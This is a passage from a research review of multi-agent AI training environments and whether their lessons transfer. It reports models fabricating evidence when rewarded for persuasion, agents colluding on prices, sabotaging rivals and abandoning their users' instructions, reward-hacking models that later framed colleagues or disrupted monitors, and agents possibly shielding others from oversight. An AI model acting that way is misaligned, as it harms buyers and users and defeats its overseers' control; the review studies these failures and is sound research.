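Some of these increases are too small for the detector to establish. Llama's rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three pitches, and in two of the three runs the trained and untrained models had identical rates. El and Zou compared the detector with human labels on 20 messages for each type of harm. The detector matched the labels on 18 messages for most types and on 16 for encouragement of unsafe behaviour. A sample this small can't show whether the detector wrongly flags one honest message in a hundred, which would be enough to produce Qwen's entire starting rate in sales.

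The questions were also crude. The disinformation question covered only whether a message contained numbers missing from the source, so it would miss a false claim without a number and flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere.

The simulated buyers had little chance to resist deception. They had to buy one of the two products, never saw the original description, and never found out whether the pitch was true. Their personas were based on film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas based on age, income and similar traits, misrepresentation and populism again rose on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

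Simulated customers may also make pressure look more effective than it is. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, took 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, and had a language model write the customer's next message at several points. Among customers who did not buy, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept considering the purchase 75% of the time, and real ones 45%. Telling the model that it could lose interest did not solve the problem, because the model then made eventual buyers too reluctant.

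El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 choices. The gain in persuasiveness carried over to human readers. But these readers did not see the product facts either, so the result doesn't show how buyers would respond if they discovered a false claim.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that rewarding persuasion produces deception, using an environment where the facts are fixed. The environment was built from records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A model playing the prosecutor received a list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Its reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. With a juror who started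 at 10%, training Qwen3-4B raised the average change from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six.

A language model still checked the claims, but it could compare each one with the complete list. The models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications during training, so some of these were not deliberate lies.

Wei and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the reward depends on how far the agent moves the juror but not on how it does so. The label fits if the designer wanted honest advocacy, but if the designer wanted only convictions, the score is accurate and the defendant is harmed.

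### Price fixing and sabotage in Anthropic's tests

Agents can harm outsiders by cooperating as well as by competing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports price fixing and sabotage in separate tests of finished models, rather than in training.

In the pricing test, three to eight agents sold goods, and each had the same costs and tried to maximise its own profit. In a single round of this game, sellers should undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. One wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic does not report the prices or the number of runs. Unlike Tran and Yu, it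 did not force a price cut to see whether the other agents would punish it.

The sabotage occurred when three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language. Nobody told them about one another. Over four hours, the agents came to assume the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out of the machine and disguised harmful code as a rival's work.

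Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although Mythos models often shut the others out first. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to keep whichever version performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions.

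In another test, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. In one run they submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent's extra requests delayed every other agent.

### Whose welfare counts

The agents in the pricing test cooperated well by the standard of their own payoffs. Whether that is good depends on whether the designer counts the buyers. In the pricing game that Tran and Yu used, we can calculate the buyers' gain, meaning the value they get from their purchases beyond the price they pay. The standard formula for this type of demand is

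buyers' gain = ¼ × ln(e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1).

| | Competitive price (1.473) | Cartel price (1.925) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of both sellers | 0.446 | 0.675 |
| Buyers' gain | 0.715 | 0.327 |
| Total | 1.161 | 1.002 |

A designer who measures welfare by the sum of the agents' payoffs would conclude that the cartel raised welfare by 50%, but welfare fell by 14% if the buyers count equally.

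Mechanisms that support cooperation work just as well for a cartel. A contract that makes a lone defector compensate its victim would also stop a seller from undercutting its partner in the cartel. Tewolde and colleagues warned about this kind of collusion. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) adds that better cooperation can harm people outside the cooperating group and undermine competition that benefits society.

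*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems but does not specify who decides what is unwanted. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) leaves that decision to the platform operator, who judges whether the agents' actions harm other agents or outsiders. This is workable, but an operator who earns a commission on each sale may be slow to object when agents collude to raise prices.

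Concern for other agents is not enough either. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that thinks shutdown or surveillance harms other agents may have a motive to shield them from human oversight. No one has yet shown that such concern is linked to collusion in current models.

A designer also needs to do more than mention the outsiders in the instructions. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, So (2026) asked language models to review ambiguous safety warnings at a fictional manufacturer. Telling four models to maximise profit made them dismiss a warning 8.3 percentage points more often. Telling them to pursue profit and safety together still produced an increase of 6.4 points, which was just short of statistical significance. With safety as the only objective, there was almost no change. The effect of the profit instruction varied widely between models in the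 main experiment, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was unaffected.

### What the remedies cost

Charging for an externality requires estimating harm that may appear only later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in training shopping chatbots. The usual method rewards a chatbot for the rating it gets right after a conversation. RLHS instead simulates what happens after the purchase and shows the evaluator this outcome before they give a rating.

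In a test with 200 people, the two kinds of chatbot got almost the same immediate ratings, 3.74 out of 5 for the usual method and 3.69 for the new one. After buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the rating for the usual method fell to 2.65, while the new one's was 3.71. With the usual method, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% with the new one. The new method depends on a simulation that predicts consequences reasonably well, and Liang and colleagues expect difficulty when those consequences unfold over many stages. It also counts only the customer's interests, so it would miss harm to anyone else.

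Adding the affected people as players gives them payoffs but may not enable them to protect those payoffs. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to bargain over groceries for its own profit. When only the seller learned, it became less honest, and with one training algorithm the average price exceeded what the item was worth to the buyer. When buyer and seller learned together, the seller still became less honest, and they closed fewer deals, which reduced total welfare by up to 14% of the available gains. Each bargain was a single encounter, so a cheated buyer could not refuse to deal with the seller again.

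Repeated dealings may not be enough to keep sellers honest, however. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that AI consumers failed to discipline dishonest AI sellers over repeated interactions. Giving the sellers an explicit preference for fairness or efficiency almost eliminated dishonesty. Designers can give such preferences to the agents they train, but not to other people's agents.

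Auditing reduces the performance that the designer is training for. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of manipulative tactic that a judge detected. This cut the number of such tactics by about 55%, but the juror's change of belief grew by only about 27% during training. Starting from a model that had learned from honest examples gave a better compromise. Teaching the model to recognise fabrications was not enough alone, because it became nearly perfect at spotting them but used manipulative tactics as often as before.

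Missed violations weaken the incentive to be honest. If an auditor catches only half of the exaggerated sales in the two-seller example, the expected charge per sale falls from 6 to 3. Against an honest rival, a seller who exaggerates then earns 70 × 7 = 490, still less than the 500 earned by being honest. Against an exaggerating rival, a seller earns 350 by exaggerating and 300 by being honest. Mutual honesty and mutual exaggeration are now both equilibria, and training might lead to either. Doubling the charge restores the original incentive, but it also doubles what an honest seller loses when falsely accused.

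A designer can also make the consequences of losing less severe. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), a simulated market where agents invest in memes, agents made more harmful choices under pressure to survive. The main cause was the rule that eliminated unsuccessful agents, not the reward or the threatening language. But removing such a rule weakens the selection that a market like Economy of Minds relies on.

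### Why some environments should still make lying profitable

If designers removed every incentive to deceive, they would lose a way to find out which agents are honest. When the sellers in the example face the full charge, an honest agent and a purely selfish one behave identically, so designers can only tell them apart by testing them without the charge.

Researchers also need examples of deception to build tools that detect and correct it. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) compared a model's internal activity in honest and deceptive runs, then adjusted that activity in runs likely to become deceptive. The share of honest outcomes rose from 50.0% to 71.6%, but 13 of the 48 runs that had been honest without the adjustment became deceptive with it.

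This is a good argument for tests that tempt an agent to lie, but a weaker one for rewarding successful lies in training. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that training on examples selected for deception could make a model's lies more successful without clearly changing how often it lied. Designers can avoid that risk by freezing the policy during the test and using the recorded lies only to train a separate detector.

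Testing a frozen policy cannot reveal deception that would emerge only with further training, like the invented evidence in the Old Bailey experiment. To study this kind of deception, researchers have to train some models in environments that reward it. They can use copies that they never deploy.

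## Does behaviour learned in an artificial world carry over?

Builders of artificial training environments hope that an agent that has learned to cooperate or bargain in many games will do the same with new partners and real stakes. Sceptics expect it to learn only how to act in its training environment. Tran and Yu's self-play agent kept adding 0.50 to its costs after every price in the market had grown tenfold, which supports the sceptics. The hide-and-seek agents' practice helped them somewhat on tests of navigation and construction, which gives the builders modest support. Deployment is harder than either case because the task may change and other people respond to the agent. Trivedi and colleagues' train-test-deploy gap measures the effect of those responses.

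### Cheating in code, misconduct elsewhere

The most worrying evidence of transfer involves cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's coding environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models to misbehave in these other ways. The models had learned about the possible cheats either from the prompt or from synthetic documents used in earlier training.

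Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open environments and models, because outsiders could not inspect Anthropic's (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They trained four models on programming problems with three loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. In the other version, the prompt did not mention the loopholes, and the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about them. Both Olmo 3 models then learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

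The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved afterwards in the version with documents. The average covers six tests.

| Model and run | Average misconduct | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

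One test, framing a colleague, accounts for more than four fifths of the average in the first row. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison groups in the same way but with the loopholes closed. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than its comparison group. The difference was less certain for Olmo 7B because its comparison group had also drifted towards misconduct.

Cheating may not be the only cause of the misbehaviour, because Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model misbehaved more after training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, the larger GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but misbehaved less than before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as highly generalisable. The results from open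 models suggest that reward hacking can lead to other misconduct, but that a designer cannot predict when.

Closing the loopholes stops a model from practising the cheat, but the evidence on other countermeasures is weaker. Golechha and colleagues tried inoculation prompting, and commenters on their post agreed that the result was hard to interpret because rates of misconduct were low and the error bars were wide. The synthetic documents in *Shallow Beliefs* did not prevent wider misconduct.

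Better environments may also have wide effects. While investigating cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, and hypothesised that updated training environments had caused the decrease. Its pre-release audits had missed the biased reasoning, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for it.

### Six bargaining games

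Useful skills may transfer to new settings less easily than bad habits do. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on each of six games, then tested every copy on all six. In Deal-or-No-Deal, two players divide books, hats and balls that each values differently. CaSiNo is similar, but with camping supplies. Players negotiate a price in Craigslist and Marketplace, five terms of a contract in Job Interview, and a meeting time in Calendar.

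Every score runs from 0 to 1. In the price games, the score is the share of the bargaining range that the agent wins. If a seller will accept as little as 60 and a buyer will pay up to 100, a price of 70 gives the buyer a score of 30/40, or 0.75.

| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
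| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| CaSiNo | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Craigslist | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Job Interview | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Calendar | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Marketplace | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.84 |

Training on one game raised the score on that game by an average of 0.23. The average change on the other games was only 0.004, and nearly all the large gains there came from the two price games, where training on either one raised the score on the other. Excluding that pair, training on one game lowered the score on another by an average of 0.013. Calendar training was the most harmful, roughly halving the Craigslist score.

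A single model can learn all six games, but the order matters. Hua and colleagues trained one copy on each game in turn. They put Calendar first, where it could do the least harm, and Job Interview last, because later training tended to erase what the model had learned from it. This copy averaged 0.627, about the same as GPT-5.2. A copy trained in a deliberately bad order averaged 0.562. Choosing the good order required measuring beforehand how training on each game affected the others, which a designer cannot do for a task nobody has anticipated.

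These scores measure how well an agent bargains for its own side. In the price games, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the skill that transferred was hard bargaining, not cooperation. There is less evidence on whether learned cooperation carries over. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained with Advantage Alignment resisted exploitation by greedy agents, but this test changed only the partner and not the game.

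### Cooperation over long histories

Training aimed at something else can also change how much a model cooperates. After pretraining, developers usually train a language model to imitate demonstrations of good answers, and then to produce answers that people or scoring programs prefer. In *CoopShift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven families of small open models at all three stages. Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty. The table averages results over the six games with two actions.

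| Stage of training | Change in cooperation when 40 rounds are visible instead of 2 | Families in which it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 |
| After demonstrations | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 |
| After preferences or rewards | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 |

Tests with a single decision gave different results. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everybody, the fully trained models cooperated 2.7 points more than the models trained only on demonstrations. In repeated play with forty visible rounds, they cooperated 7.3 points less, and the difference shifted in the same direction in all seven families. A designer who tested only single decisions could therefore choose the model that cooperates less in repeated play.

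In a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with forty visible rounds, the pretrained models cooperated about 54% of the time, compared with 14% and 10% at the later training stages. The 54% rate is close to what random choice would produce, and it hardly changed when the benefits of cooperating did. The pretrained models' choices may therefore have depended little on the payoffs. If so, post-training reduced cooperation by teaching the models to respond to incentives that favoured defection, not by destroying goodwill.

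Results from one game can also be a poor guide to another. In *The Memory Curse*, Llama-4-Scout cooperated at least 99.9% of the time in one dilemma, no matter how many past rounds it saw. In another, it always cooperated when it saw no past rounds, but cooperated less than 1% of the time when it saw one or two and 99.3% of the time when it saw three.

### The same traders under five sets of rules

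Researchers now fill simulated economies with language models to study policies and to test agents. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the traders the same and changed only the rules of exchange. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades, with total gains of 70 + 45 + 5 = 120, because the fourth buyer values the item at less than the fourth seller's cost.

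| Rules | Share of possible gains realised | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|
| Call market: sealed bids, which a central rule matches | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous auction: traders arrive in turn and accept or post offers | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Sellers post fixed prices | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Buyers post fixed prices | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Random pairs each exchange one proposal | 56.4% | 1.91 |

The rules also determined which side gained more. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices but only 14.3% when buyers did, because the side that posted prices tended to make generous offers.

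No model did best under every set of rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash realised all of the possible gains in the call market but only 35.2% in the continuous auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 realised 63.8% in the call market and 81.4% in the continuous auction. The call market is easier because its matching rule selects the trades, so a high score there is little evidence that an agent can judge when to accept an offer. The experiment shows that results can depend on the rules, but it used one small market and models with no training for it, so it doesn't show how much the rules matter in other markets.

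### A town where wages barely moved

A larger simulation can look realistic but lack ordinary economic links. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 language-model agents. The agents worked, shopped and ran businesses, and the researchers accounted for every rupee.

When twelve times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose 4.62-fold. Total wages rose by only 3%, which could easily be due to chance, and the agents changed about 0.3% of 3,981 menu prices. In another test, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen simulated days later, the agents still held 96.7% of the money. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, though thirteen days is a short time to spend it.

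The agents could change prices but did so only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions per run. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the design made menus sticky. They did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would alone have changed the result. The failure rate of invitations to talk could also have misled an observer. Between 94% and 97% failed, mainly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could join, but the agents kept sending them.

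Replacing the language model changed every measured outcome. Median wealth was 23% lower with GPT-OSS-20B than with a Qwen model. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, although that test had only six pairs of runs. The ranking of agents by wealth hardly changed over two weeks, with a correlation of 0.96 between the first and last rankings. In the only run that lasted 26 weeks, the correlation was 0.75.

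### Traders that do and do not resemble people

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with human traders in a classic experiment on financial bubbles. A share pays an average of 0.7 per period and cash earns 5%, so the share is worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. In 19 markets of human traders, the average price typically missed that value by about 21. In markets made up of copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the error was less than 1. Henning and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use such markets to imitate human ones.

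Those models are now outdated, and later results are more varied. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, adapted the same experiment for fourteen newer models and found familiar human biases, such as selling winning shares and keeping losing ones. Changing the prompt could enlarge or shrink bubbles. However, the models acted on their stated forecasts much more consistently than people do.

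Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where six traders forecast a price and the forecasts help to set it:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The price is 60, the asset's true value, if everyone forecasts 60, but it rises to about 98 if everyone forecasts 100, so a shared optimistic forecast turns out nearly correct. Human groups produced bubbles in five of six markets. When all the forecasters in a market were copies of the same model, five models produced bubbles, three kept the price at or near 60, and seven did neither, mostly making systematic forecasting errors.

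Models behaved differently when they were grouped with other models. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 when grouped with copies of itself. With five copies of Qwen3-14B, which chases trends, it began following trends too, earned more than its partners and made the price swings worse. Saxena and colleagues also combined six models that had each behaved consistently on their own, and bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs.

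The designer's choice of simulated traders affects what an agent learns. An agent that trains among traders who always price correctly gets no practice with a bubble. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on jobs, argues that simulated agents let researchers examine futures for which no data exist. It also warns that the simulated agents' behaviour may reflect quirks of the underlying model rather than the population being studied. Such quirks are especially hard to detect when there are no data to compare the behaviour with.

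### Economic world models as training environments

*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training AI agents in economic world models, which are simulators that generate the next state of an economy from the decisions of its households, firms and banks. Agents would learn in these models and try out actions there before taking them in the real economy. Agents that improve would then join the simulated population, which would make the simulator more realistic and the next round of training better.

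The loop could also reinforce mistakes. If the simulated households never spend a windfall, an agent learns that cash grants do nothing for shops. Putting that agent back into the simulation as a shopkeeper would not correct the error and might add to it. Correcting it requires evidence from outside the loop that real households spend windfalls.

Few simulated economies are checked against new real-world data while they run. Han and colleagues sorted 737 published models into six levels. The agents follow fixed rules at the first level, adapt at the second, and are language models at the third. At the fourth they acquire lasting new skills, and at the fifth the economy's own rules evolve. A model reaches the sixth only if researchers keep correcting it against new data from the real world as it runs. Most of the recent growth is in the first three levels, and the sixth is almost empty. Mi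 and colleagues tuned their economy to national statistics in advance. This is useful, but it does not show when the simulation starts to drift. Under the Lucas critique, even a model that matches current data may fail once the rules change.

### Sealed and permeable economies

A simulation can get real-world feedback only if it is connected to the world, and that connection can also let harm out. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes markets where AI agents trade with one another as sandbox economies. It classifies them by whether someone built them on purpose or they arose as companies deployed agents, and by whether they are sealed off from the human economy or permeable, meaning that events on one side can affect the other.

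Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without intervention, a large and permeable agent economy will emerge by accident. They compare the danger to the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. In a permeable economy, a similar failure among agents could spread to people's savings. One possible barrier is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. They also suggest that agents for high-risk sectors may need testing in a sealed economy first.

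Tomašev and colleagues write, however, that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", since agents must eventually deal with people and ordinary businesses. In a sealed economy, a designer can run training experiments that would be dangerous elsewhere, but nobody has anything real to lose. To find out how an agent treats other people's money, the designer must at some point let it handle some, and can limit the damage by keeping the amounts small.

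### What a convincing test would look like

A good test of transfer begins with a written prediction. Suppose a designer believes that training with a mixed pool of co-players teaches a model to cooperate with strangers. The designer trains one group of models this way and trains a second group in the same game for the same length of time, with each model playing only against copies of itself. Before either group is tested, the designer and a sceptic each write down how much more often they expect the first group to cooperate in a new task, such as sharing a limited purchasing budget.

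The new task should differ in its rules, partners and stakes. The agents might negotiate in ordinary language instead of choosing between two moves, meet other companies' agents and human customers, and spend real money. Melting Pot tests agents with new partners but keeps the world the same. Changing the rules, partners and stakes one at a time, as well as together, can show which change makes the behaviour disappear.

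Several studies offer useful precautions. Golechha and colleagues gave a comparison group the same training without the loopholes, to separate the effect of cheating from the effect of training in general. Regmi and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and rules for excluding data in advance, and stated which results would prove them wrong, but had 9 runs per condition instead of the planned 30. The test must also last long enough for histories to build up, given how much cooperation changed in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

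The prediction should cover cases where cooperating would be wrong. An agent that shares a budget fairly but joins a price-fixing agreement has learned to go along with its partners. If the first group cooperates more by the predicted margin and refuses to fix prices, the designer has good evidence that the intended lesson carried over. If the group keeps its advantage with new partners but loses it under new rules, the models have probably learned to play one game well.
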